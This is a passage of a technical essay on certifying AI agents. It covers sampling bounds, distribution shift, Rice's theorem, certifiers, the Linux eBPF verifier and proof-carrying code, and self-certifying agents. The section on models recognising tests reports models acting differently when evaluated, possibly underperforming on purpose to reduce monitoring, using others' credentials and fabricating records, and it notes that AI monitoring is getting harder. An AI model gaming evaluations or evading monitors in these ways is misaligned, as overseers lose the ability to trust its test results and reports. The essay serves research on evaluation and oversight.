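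> P(rule passes the agent under μ0) + P(rule fails the agent under μ1) ≤ 1

Both terms are probabilities of a correct verdict, so at least one of them would be 1/2 or less.

The proof deals only with the breadth axiom, which allows a share δ of failures. It starts with a distribution μ0 under which the agent never fails, then constructs μ1 by assigning probability ε, greater than δ, to one task the agent fails and scaling down the probabilities of all other tasks. But an evaluator can tell these two distributions apart by watching for a failure. Suppose δ is 5%, ε is 10%, and the rule passes the agent if it sees no failure in 50 tasks. Under μ0 the rule is always right. Under μ1 it is wrong only if the failing task never comes up, which has probability 0.9^50, or about 0.005. The probabilities of a correct verdict under the two distributions therefore add up to about 1.995.

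The mistake is in the last step. Majumdar correctly shows that the probability of any set of records under μ1 is at least (1 − ε)^n times its probability under μ0. The conclusion would need a factor of 1, but for n = 50 the factor is 0.005, so the inequality is almost uninformative.

A pair of distributions on either side of δ works much better. Let δ be 10%, and suppose the agent fails with probability 10% under μ0, which satisfies the axiom, and 10.01% under μ1, which violates it. One can generate the two samples together so that each pair of draws differs with probability only 0.0001, so all 50 draws agree with probability at least 0.995. Any rule therefore passes the agent almost equally often under both distributions. A rule that is right 95% of the time under μ0 is right at most 5.5% of the time under μ1.

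For larger samples, we move the two failure rates closer together. In general, let g(x) be the probability that the rule passes the agent when the bad task has probability x. For a fixed n, g is a polynomial in x, so it is continuous at δ. If g(δ) is at most 1/2, the rule wrongly fails the agent at x = δ at least half the time. If g(δ) is above 1/2, g is also above 1/2 for x slightly greater than δ, where the rule should fail the agent. Either way, some distribution makes the rule wrong with probability at least 1/2.

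This proves Majumdar's verbal claim that no rule keeps its error below 1/2 for all distributions, but not the printed inequality, which is false for the breadth axiom. A rule that passes the agent when the sample contains no failures always passes it more often under the distribution with fewer failures, so the sum is always above 1, though only slightly when the two failure rates are close.

The repaired theorem is much weaker than its title, "Uniform Non-Identifiability", suggests, because identification fails only when the failure rate is near the threshold δ. Testing an agent on 18,445 sampled tasks is enough to distinguish a failure rate of at most 9% from one of at least 11% with 95% confidence, for any task distribution μ. The evaluator must be able to sample from μ but does not need to know what it is.

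### How far the distribution has to shift

A test under μ is of limited use if the agent later meets tasks from another distribution. According to Majumdar's Theorem 6.2, if the agent fails on even one task, then for every η between δ and 1, some distribution within total variation distance η of μ violates the breadth axiom. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tasks.

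That much is correct, but Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" shifts can overturn the axiom. The theorem doesn't support this, because it requires the size of the shift, η, to be greater than the allowed failure rate, δ. If the axiom allows a 10% failure rate, the theorem shows only that shifts of more than 10% can overturn it.

The size of the shift really depends on how often the agent already fails. Let f be its failure rate under μ, with f at most δ. If a share w of the tasks now consists of failures and the rest still come from μ, the new failure rate is f + w(1 − f). This exceeds δ once w is greater than (δ − f)/(1 − f). In total variation the corresponding distance is δ − f, and no smaller shift can violate the axiom, since a shift of size η raises the probability of failure by at most η. For δ = 10%:

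| Current failure rate f | Share of failures to mix in | Distance in total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 8.2% | 8% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5% |
| 9% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 9.9% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

The axiom fails just above these values. A tiny shift is enough only if the agent barely qualifies. Majumdar also infers that scaling up an agent does not remove its sensitivity to the distribution. Some sensitivity remains, but reducing the failure rate from 9% to 2% makes the tolerable shift eight times as large.

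A lemma in the paper's appendix correctly shows that an arbitrarily small shift can increase the failure rate, but an increase from 2% to 2.1% is still within a 10% limit. Theorem 6.5, on robustness, contains the same error. The robustness axiom allows a perturbation, such as a paraphrase of the instructions, to reduce the agent's score on a share δ of the tasks. Majumdar claims that the axiom fails if the perturbation reduces the score on any positive share, but the proof uses the inequality 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which holds only for δ = 0.

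If an agent completes 299 sampled tasks without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. If the requirement allows a 5% failure rate, the agent also meets it under every distribution within a distance of 4% from the one used in the test. Similarly, a shift of size η in the distribution can lower a mean score by at most η. Testing against a stricter standard than the requirement therefore gives some protection against change, as long as someone can estimate roughly how large the change might be.

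### A test of easy questions

Benchmarks for AI models are seldom random samples of the tasks people give those models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models at Google on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related ones.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the five models' scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five would therefore meet a 95% threshold on single tries but miss it on consistency.

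An agent's success rate on single tries does not determine how often it succeeds on repeated tries of the same task. Suppose one agent always fails on 3% of tasks and always succeeds on the others, while another has a 3% chance of failing each run on every task. Both score 97% on a single try. If a task counts only when four tries in a row succeed, the first agent still scores 97%, but the second falls to 0.97^4, or about 89%. This difference matters to someone who wants to delegate a task without checking the result, so they have to specify how many tries in a row must succeed when they set the threshold.

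The percentages describe this set of questions, and Hoeffding's inequality can't extend them to everyday use. A family's lead question could enter the exam only if at least one of five chosen models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is harder than a random selection of easy questions. In an extreme case, an agent that fails on 1% of all questions would fail every question in an exam made up of its own failures. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more everyday questions that current models get wrong, which will keep the exam difficult in the same way.

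The questions within a family aren't independent. If the 544 questions were independent random draws, the single-try score would be within about 0.06 of the true mean with 95% confidence. If an agent always got all four questions in a family right or all four wrong, the test would in effect have only 136 draws, and the error could be twice as large.

The mix of questions also affects the error rate. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A company may therefore see fewer errors than the overall score suggests if it uses a model only for text, and more if it uses the model to read photographs. The exam is meant to expose unreliable behaviour, not to estimate a failure rate in use, so none of this is a fault in it.

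### Models that recognise a test

An agent with fixed weights can behave differently in a test only if something in its input is different, such as an odd file name or an implausible reply from a tool. If μ describes everything the agent sees, a test with such differences draws from another distribution, so the assumption that the agent behaves the same in tests is part of the assumption that test tasks are drawn from μ. If every test task contains such a difference, the total variation distance between the test distribution and μ can be as large as 1, even though the test tasks look the same as real ones to the people who wrote them.

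OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an attempt to measure whether models behave differently in tests than in real use. The details here come from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test, which checks whether a model respects warnings, and in similar situations from anonymised logs of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they know that someone is testing them.

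In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their test cases match the real ones only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

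A larger sample would not have closed the gap of 10 to 37 points. The sampling error is at most 5 points with 738 test cases, at 95% confidence, and would be negligible with a million. The test was still somewhat useful for comparing models, because OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

If the gap had a known upper limit b, a tester could subtract it, and a test average of 0.90 on 738 tasks would support a mean of at least 0.85 − b in use. Such limits are rarely available. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema 2026, on LessWrong) discusses Anthropic's safety audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal state concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema objects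 that Anthropic reports almost nothing about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. If performance tests were like those audits, and the judge was right about every transcript, b could be anything up to 0.43.

We can't assume that test results err in a particular direction. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers it possible that a model would deliberately do badly in a test, for instance to reduce later monitoring. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

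Making tests more realistic should reduce b. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them while another model simulates the replies of any tools. Inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal the simulation, and newer models are better at spotting them. OpenAI also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, and they have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. A single case refutes a claim that a model never does such things. But the search does not provide a failure rate, because the agents choose each situation based on the model's earlier responses, so the situations are neither random nor independent.

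Watching the agent in actual use removes the artificial signs, but someone or something has to notice the failures. Developers often use a second AI model as a monitor to read the agent's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. If a monitor independently misses half of all failures, 299 tasks without an alarm support a failure rate below 2% instead of 1%. If nobody knows what share it misses, those tasks support no particular rate.

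## Certificates and conservative checks

Rice's theorem rules out a certifier that always returns a correct yes or no, but not one that may also return "undecided". A certifier is sound if it never approves a bad agent. One that returned "undecided" every time would never be wrong, so sound certifiers should be compared by how many good agents they can approve.

One way to ensure soundness is to require a certificate for every approval, which is finite evidence that a checking program can verify. Pérez-Acle requires the check to finish for every proposed certificate, although the search for a valid one may go on forever. For the property "opens the safe at some point", the certificate can be a number of steps. The checker runs the program for that many steps and checks whether the safe opens.

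A property has certificates of this kind exactly when it is semi-decidable. If some procedure confirms the property, the number of steps it takes on a given program can serve as the certificate. Conversely, if the property has certificates, a procedure can confirm it by trying every possible certificate in turn.

### Completed runs as evidence

A list of completed runs can prove that an agent's mean score is above 0.8. Take a deterministic agent and the earlier tasks with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let an unanswered task score 0. A certificate might look like this:

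| Task | Probability | Steps needed | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1,200 | 1 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 800,000 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

The checker runs the agent on the three tasks for the listed numbers of steps, confirms the scores and adds up the contributions, which total 0.8125. The agent's mean will be at least that high even if it fails or never answers the remaining tasks.

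Pérez-Acle's Theorem 2, the version of the Rice–Shapiro theorem for visible behaviour, describes when such evidence is enough:

Certificates can confirm every program in a category defined by visible behaviour exactly when a procedure can list a suitable set of finite records of observed events. The set is suitable if the programs in the category are exactly those whose behaviour matches at least one record.

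A certificate can be any evidence that a program can check, including a mathematical proof about the agent's code, so the theorem also limits what proofs can establish. A short proof can show that a particular program never opens the safe, which a record of its first million steps can't. But no sound proof system can prove this for every program that never opens the safe.

If every program in a category has a certificate, the category can also be described by a list of finite records. For each finite record, we write a program that reproduces the record from a table and does nothing else, then search for a certificate for that program. The list consists of the records for which we find one. By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, every program in the category has a finite part of its behaviour that is already enough for membership, and extra behaviour never removes a program from the category. The list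 therefore covers the whole category.

As with the original theorem, "mean above 0.8" passes this test, while "mean at least 0.8" and "never commits a violation" fail it.

Pérez-Acle advises writing rules so that a visible act establishes compliance, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. A performance requirement could be to solve at least 100 tasks from a fixed list of 120. Such rules are easier to certify but may be weaker, since a program can publish its statement and still open the safe afterwards.

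### A safe program that the certifier misses

A sound certifier for "never opens the safe" must miss some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one down. Let q be a program that does the following:

1. Go through all possible certificates, looking for one that proves that q never opens the safe.
2. If the search finds a valid certificate, open the safe.

If a valid certificate for q existed, q would find it and open the safe, so the certifier would have approved an unsafe program. A sound certifier therefore has no certificate for q. The search never ends and q never opens the safe, so q is a safe program that the certifier cannot approve.

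The text of q consists of the certifier and a fixed wrapper. If the certifier has n bits, q has n bits plus a constant, so the certifier misses a program of about its own size. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple certifiers, one of which approved any program whose text did not contain the forbidden operation. The certifiers were 64 to 409 characters long and the wrapper was about 940, so the constant was larger than n in these cases. The constant matters less for a certifier with thousands of lines of code.

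Anyone who trusts the certifier can work out that q is safe and add it to the list of approved programs by hand. The extended certifier is still sound, but the same construction produces another safe program that it misses. Every sound certifier misses infinitely many safe programs, because if it missed only finitely many, one could add them all by hand.

The construction also works for an exact performance threshold. Suppose a certifier issues certificates for "mean at least 1", and let an agent do the following on task i:

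1. Check the first i possible certificates for the claim that this agent has a mean of at least 1.
2. If one of them is valid, give a wrong answer. Otherwise give the correct one.

A valid certificate would make the agent fail all tasks from some point on, so its mean would be below 1 and the certificate would be false. If the certifier is sound, the agent therefore never receives a certificate and solves every task. The agent also always halts, because each check ends.

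The same trick does not falsify the claim "mean above 0.8". Suppose the agent solves the first few tasks, finds a certificate that lists these runs, and then answers every later task wrongly. The runs in the certificate already contribute more than 0.8 to the mean, so the claim remains true.

### Separators

A gatekeeper often has some freedom in which programs to let through. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs that the gatekeeper must admit from those it must refuse, and leaves the rest to its discretion. A separator is a set that contains every program in the first group and none in the second. Theorem 4 gives the condition for success:

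- A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet both requirements exactly when some separator is decidable.
- A gatekeeper that may keep some programs waiting forever can meet them exactly when some separator is semi-decidable.

This holds because the set of programs that a successful gatekeeper admits is a separator, and any suitable separator can serve as the admission rule.

Suppose the gatekeeper must admit agents with a mean of at least 0.76 and refuse those with a mean of at most 0.74. If all agents halt, the agents accepted by the earlier certifier, which uses seven tasks and a margin of 0.01, form a decidable separator. The certifier may accept or refuse an agent with a mean of 0.75.

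If some agents never answer, no decidable separator exists, because the reduction from the halting problem produces agents with means of 0 and 0.86. The condition "mean above 0.74" is still a semi-decidable separator. Using certificates of completed runs, the gatekeeper eventually admits every agent it must admit and never admits one it must refuse, though it may never reach a decision on some agents.

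Giving the gatekeeper discretion to reject safe programs helps only if that discretion covers the hard cases. Suppose each program is labelled "urgent" or "optional", and the gatekeeper must admit every safe urgent program. It may reject any optional program, so it has discretion over infinitely many safe programs. But any program can be labelled "urgent", so a gatekeeper that met this obligation could confirm any safe program once it carried that label, and no procedure can do this.

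A separator can also be as simple as the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. Checking whether a program has this form is easy, and every such program is safe, but the set leaves out nearly everything a user might want to run.

Pérez-Acle measured how much a crude list leaves out by examining every model of a certain kind with three, four or five states. For safety, the list included only models in which no state contains the forbidden operation. These made up 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. The other safe models contain the forbidden operation in a state that they never reach, and larger models can have more such states. For the confidentiality rule, the list included only models that publish nothing, which made up 35.3% of the compliant models with three states and 10.9% of those with five.

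These losses come from inspecting the text without working out which parts of it matter. Undecidability isn't the cause, because one can classify a finite model exactly by following its run. In another experiment, Pérez-Acle used more careful methods on all 483,641 valid programs with one to four instructions in a small language. The methods returned a verdict only if finite evidence supported it. They settled 98.2% of the programs for the safety rule and were never wrong.

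### How Linux checks programs

The eBPF verifier is a conservative check in everyday use. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program there could crash the machine, so the verifier checks each program before the kernel runs it.

*eBPF verifier*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes checking a program in two steps. The first examines the possible paths through the program and rejects loops, although current kernels accept some whose length they can bound. In the second, the verifier follows the paths and tracks the range of values each register could hold. If a branch is taken only when a value is greater than 8, for instance, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on that branch. It rejects the program if these ranges would allow any memory access outside the permitted area.

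A range can include values that never occur, so the verifier rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example with an 800-byte buffer. The program writes u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most 800 − u bytes starting at position u. The second write can't go past byte u + (800 − u) = 800, so the program is safe.

The verifier, however, records separate ranges for the starting position u and the length 800 − u, each from 0 to 800. Adding these ranges gives an end point between 0 and 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program. The separate ranges do not record that a later start means a shorter write. Undecidability does not cause this rejection, since there are only 801 values of u to try. The verifier uses ranges because they take little computation.

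Such rejections create extra work for developers. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) found 72 changes in popular eBPF projects that developers had made only to get safe programs past the verifier. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to simplify a large program or split it into smaller ones. The developers of one caching system had to divide its code into seven programs when two would have been enough.

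Type checkers in ordinary programming languages are conservative in a similar way. Many reject a program that adds a number to a word, even if the faulty line never runs. No procedure can always tell whether a line will run, so the checker requires every line to be correct.

Jia and colleagues propose replacing the eBPF verifier with the checks built into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The Rust compiler checks how a program uses memory, and a timer stops programs that run too long, so nobody has to determine whether a program would have stopped on its own. Users must, however, trust the Rust compiler and its associated tools.

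### Programs that arrive with a proof

A gatekeeper can admit more programs if the supplier does the difficult reasoning. In proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in 1997, an untrusted supplier provides a program together with a proof that it satisfies the recipient's safety policy. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one.

Sun (2025) proposed such a system for Linux in the patch series *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. It comes into play only when the ordinary verifier is about to reject a program:

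1. The kernel writes down the condition under which the program would break the rule. In the buffer example, this is that u lies between 0 and 800 and the second write ends after byte 800.
2. A separate program outside the kernel, called a solver, looks for a proof that this condition is contradictory.
3. The kernel checks every step of the proof. If the proof is valid, the verifier continues.

The proof for the buffer example has 33 steps. Twenty of them show that the starting position is still u after the conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The essential step is the equation u + (800 − u) = 800, which contradicts the claim that the write ends after byte 800.

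The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel doesn't depend on their being correct, because a checker of about 5,000 lines rejects false proofs. With proofs, the kernel could accept 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. Sun later explained that the 512 are compiled files that cause different behaviour in the verifier, and that some come from the same source code, so they are not all independent.

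The system is sound only if its checker is. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to describe the checker mathematically. Some of its algebraic rules were invalid. For some kinds of step, the checker read the premises and then accepted whatever conclusion the supplier had written. Cai and colleagues used such bugs to forge certificates that would let unsafe programs into the kernel. Sun's tests had found no memory errors in the checker, but some of the new bugs made it read or write outside its own memory.

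Cai and colleagues then wrote a replacement called Keel and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the condition is contradictory. They also proved that its running time grows at most linearly with input size, so nobody can stall the kernel with an enormous false proof. Keel accepts every genuine certificate that the old checker accepted and rejects the forged ones.

The proof about Keel relies on the C compiler, on a mathematical description of the kernel's functions, and on the ordinary verifier, which generates the condition to refute. If that condition is wrong, Keel may correctly confirm a proof that doesn't show the program is safe. This is a realistic concern, since *eBPF Misbehavior Detection* (Lyu, Dwivedi and Bourgeat, 2025) notes that bugs in the verifier can make it accept unsafe programs.

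### Building AI systems with guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-part framework shared by several research programmes that aim to give AI systems guarantees of this kind. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. For a performance threshold, the world model would include the environments and the task distribution, and the specification would include the score and the threshold.

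The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues don't accept a limit that comes from testing alone, because it assumes that the system will meet the same kinds of input in use as it did in the tests.

A learned neural network is much harder to reason about than a short eBPF program. One option is to turn what the network has learned into ordinary code and verify the code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this among its research directions and notes that it would cover only some of a system's abilities. A physicist could write a program that steers a rocket, for example, but could not write down exactly how they recognise their mother.

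Another option is to leave the agent unchanged and certify its actions. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) suggests that an agent attach certificates to some or all of its proposed actions, showing that they satisfy an agreed condition. Like Melo and colleagues' output filter, this approach suits prohibitions better than performance thresholds.

### Specifying the tasks and the score

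A certificate proves only that an agent meets the threshold for the specified task distribution and score. Suppose the score for a customer service agent is the share of requests it closes. An agent that closes every request without helping anyone has a mean score of 1, and a certificate stating this would be valid.

Großmann doubts that people can specify the right target for AI systems in general. People disagree about what they want, their views change, and the systems may influence those views. The right verdict can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. For instance, an AI system might help a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. This seems harmless, but would look different if a new pathogen turned out to rely on a very similar interaction.

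Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that a chatbot's advice can cause it in complicated ways. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal specification, and that a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. This reply is fair about the score, because a test on 738 sampled tasks depends on the scoring formula just as much as a certificate does. It doesn't extend to the task distribution, because a tester can draw tasks from the requests that real users send, while a certifier needs to know the tasks' probabilities, or at least lower bounds on them, and nobody knows these for most real work.

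The world model can also be wrong. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof covers n steps of operation, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The proof then supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n that the system meets the specification in reality. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

If the true score is hard to define, one can certify a simpler substitute. The danger is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. For example, the share of closed requests may be a reasonable guide to helpfulness until developers select agents by it.

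This danger is smaller if the substitute can never exceed the true score. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative specifications, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety, and the same idea works for performance. Suppose the task is to write a sorting program, and the agent scores 1 only if it also supplies a valid proof that the program sorts every list correctly. Some correct programs will score 0 because they lack a proof, but no incorrect program will score 1. If the mean of this stricter score is above 0.8, so is the true mean. This remains true even if agents are selected by the stricter score, whereas selection can destroy a correlation between a substitute and the true score.

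A certificate can also allow for uncertainty about the task distribution. An agent's mean score under a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of its mean scores under each of them. If an agent's mean score is above 0.8 on each of three kinds of question, such as legal, medical and programming questions, it is above 0.8 for every mixture of the three. The certifier doesn't need to know how often each kind of question will come up, but it still needs the distribution within each kind. The same reasoning applies to tail conditions, because the probability of a bad score under a mixture is also a weighted average.

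Specifications are easiest to write for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, and with DNA synthesisers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens.

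## Whether an agent can certify itself or its successor

A system that rewrites its own code has to judge whether the new version is good enough to run. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar argues that undecidability prevents an agent from certifying itself, and that any plan for recursive self-improvement that relies on such certification is "ill-posed".

### One self-test for every agent

According to Corollary 7.1 of the paper, no agent contains a procedure that always stops and correctly determines whether any given admissible agent satisfies the AGI predicate. The proof is that someone could copy such a procedure out of the agent and use it as a certifier, which Theorem 7.1 rules out. The corollary therefore holds for agents with unlimited time, but not for agents with a step limit and finitely many tasks.

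Even where the corollary holds, it applies to a procedure that must be right about all agents, but an agent that certifies itself only has to be right about one. A programmer can make an agent print "I meet the threshold", and the statement is true if the agent does meet it. The hard part is justifying the claim, since printing it is not evidence when an agent that falls short can print it too.

If agents have unlimited time, a manufacturer also cannot build one self-test module that reports correctly on whichever agent contains it. The agent t from the earlier reduction simulates a program p before each action. Adding the module to t's text without using it doesn't change t's behavior, so t still meets the threshold exactly when p halts. Running the module on t would therefore decide the halting problem.

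An agent can also make its self-test wrong by doing the opposite of the verdict, as the program in the budget theorem does. Anyone else who sees the verdict can get the right answer by reversing it. But someone who wanted a self-certifying agent would not write one that does this.

Time is a more practical constraint. If each of four tasks has a limit of a million steps, the certifier needs about four million. An agent can't fit that into one task, so it would need a separate budget for testing itself between tasks.

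### What a formal theory can prove about agents

Proposition 7.1 is a version of the result about proofs. Let T be a theory whose axioms a program can list, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Suppose that T is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, and that the AGI predicate is non-trivial. The proposition states that there is then no formula φ such that, for every admissible agent A,

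> T proves φ(A) if and only if A satisfies the AGI predicate.

Majumdar argues for this by supposing that φ exists and searching for a proof of φ(A) and a proof of "not φ(A)" side by side. This would decide the predicate if one search always succeeded, but that isn't guaranteed. If A fails the predicate, the assumption implies only that T does not prove φ(A), and T may not prove "not φ(A)" either. Both searches can then run forever, which is compatible with the predicate being undecidable.

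The proposition is false for "mean above θ" if every program counts as an agent and silence scores 0. Let φ(A) be the statement that A's estimated mean exceeds θ at some stage. If A's mean is above θ, Peano arithmetic can prove φ(A) by checking a finite computation step by step. Otherwise φ(A) is false, so a sound theory does not prove it. For example, if three completed runs contributed 0.8125 to an agent's mean, they can be rewritten as a proof that the mean is above 0.8.

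An agent can carry out this search on its own text. Between tasks, it runs a copy of itself on a growing set of tasks and announces that it has passed once their contributions to its mean add up to more than θ. Given enough time, every agent with a mean above θ can certify itself this way, and an agent with a mean of θ or below never makes the announcement.

The proposition is true for "mean at least θ", but for a different reason. A program can list all the theorems of T, and therefore all agents A for which T proves φ(A). If these were exactly the agents with a mean of at least θ, that condition would be semi-decidable, but it is Π2-complete and therefore not semi-decidable. This argument does not depend on T being sound, so adding false axioms would not help.

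Majumdar compares the proposition to Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines which arithmetical sentences are true. The comparison is misleading, because a formula of arithmetic can define which agents have a mean of at least θ. The formula is "for every n, there is a stage at which the estimate exceeds θ − 1/n." It is true of exactly those agents, but T does not prove it for all of them.

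### Is self-improvement ill-posed?

A self-improving system that verifies its successors does not need a decision procedure for the AGI predicate, though Majumdar argues that it implicitly assumes one. It can adopt the successors it manages to verify and reject the rest, as the Linux kernel does with the programs it checks, but it will reject some good successors. "Ill-posed" is also the wrong word for an undecidable problem, since the halting problem is undecidable but well defined.

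A system can establish that its successor is better without establishing that the successor is generally intelligent. Suppose both versions always halt and are scored on the earlier tasks, which have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and so on. If the first seven tasks contribute 0.70 to the old version's mean, the remaining tasks can add at most 1/128, so its mean is below 0.71. If the first seven contribute 0.72 to the new version's mean, the new version is better.

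### Predicting the effect of a rewrite

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* contains a more specific theorem about self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita represents one step of self-modification by a computable rule that turns any program into a new one. The rule must be semantic, so that if two programs compute the same function, their new versions do too. Let P be the property that the system is supposed to keep, and suppose that

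1. the program that never answers lacks P, and so does its new version;
2. at least one program has P but loses it when rewritten.

Theorem 7 states that no algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether the rewrite preserves its status, meaning that the old and new versions both have P or both lack it. The proof is correct. Preserving status is a semantic property of the old program, and Rice's theorem applies because the silent program has this property and the program in the second assumption lacks it.

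Corollary 4 is the stronger claim that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will have P even if we know that the current one does. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, a program has P if it answers every input, and the rewrite deletes all its answers except the one on input 0. Every program with P therefore loses it, so an algorithm that always returns "no" is right about all of them. The original problem is undecidable here only because we can't always tell whether the program had P before the rewrite.

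For some other rewrites, the claim is true. Suppose the threshold is a mean of 0.4, and an agent solves task 0 at once but on every other task runs a program p and answers correctly only after p halts. Its mean is 1 if p halts and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it passes either way. A rewrite that makes the agent ignore task 0 lowers the mean to 0.5 if p halts and 0 if it doesn't, so the new version passes only if p halts. No algorithm can predict for every such agent whether the new version will pass, even though all the old versions do.

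Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that a certificate can last only if the system eventually stops changing its behaviour, and that such a system is no longer general. There is a simple counterexample. Suppose the threshold is a mean of at least 0.5. Each new version treats task 0 as the old one did, and solves each later task i if and only if the old one solved task i − 1. An agent that at first solves only task 0 then solves two tasks, then three, and so on. Its mean rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and keeps rising. Every version still solves task 0, so a one-line proof shows that they all pass.

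This rewrite satisfies the assumptions of Theorem 7, so the general question is undecidable for it. The answer is still obvious for an agent that solves every task except task 0, because its score falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

Another theorem in the paper shows that for any check that examines only finitely many inputs at each stage, there is a series of versions that all pass the check but are each wrong on some input it doesn't examine. This matters if an agent must be right on every input, but much less if it is judged by its mean score, because an agent that solves the first seven tasks has a mean of at least 127/128 whatever it does on the rest.

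The paper describes two ways to limit the problem. Developers can allow only a fixed set of rewrites that preserve the property, which reduces the system's ability to improve. They can also stop the system after each rewrite and check the new version before it runs, because otherwise the new version would act unchecked until the check finished.

### A tower of supervisors

One could ask a second AI system to check the first, and a third to check the second. Research on scalable oversight explores related ideas, such as having two systems debate in front of a judge. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no such tower provides an unconditional guarantee:

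1. A supervisor that is weaker than the system it supervises can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, so it can miss violations.
2. An adequate supervisor must therefore be a general, self-modifying system itself.
3. By Theorem 7, no algorithm can decide whether such a supervisor will keep working correctly after it modifies itself.
4. Another supervisor on top has the same problem, so the highest one is always uncertified.

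The first step leaves out that a supervisor can read a program as well as watch it run. A proof about a program's text can cover infinitely many inputs, and a simple program can check the proof, as in the Linux proposal. The second step also assumes, without an argument, that a supervisor must modify itself, but a proof checker can stay unchanged while the system it supervises changes. The third step applies a theorem about all programs to one supervisor, which may well have a proof of correctness, as the checker Keel does.

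The tower has to end somewhere, just as users of Keel have to trust its compiler. This is also true for programs that never change, and it has little to do with Rice's theorem.

### The Gödel machine

Long before these papers, Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a self-improving system that doesn't need a general decision procedure. The machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function to maximise, such as total expected reward. It works as follows:

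1. It searches through possible replacements for its own code, together with possible proofs.
2. It looks for a proof that switching to a particular replacement now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. When it finds one, it makes the switch. The replacement may change any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it continues to search, so the comparison accounts for any better replacement it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each switch is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for an alternative.

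The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, not calculate either one. Suppose it can earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program begins with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof may then show that it should interrupt the set-up and start pressing.

Schmidhuber replies to the objection from Rice's theorem that the machine ignores any change it can't prove useful. The machine is therefore a sound certifier that misses some good successors, which Rice's theorem permits. He adds that the theorem's infinite domains are irrelevant to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

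The guarantee is only as reliable as the axioms. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that they are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If one axiom is the false claim that the lever always gives a reward, the machine may correctly derive that it should rewrite itself as a program that only presses the lever.

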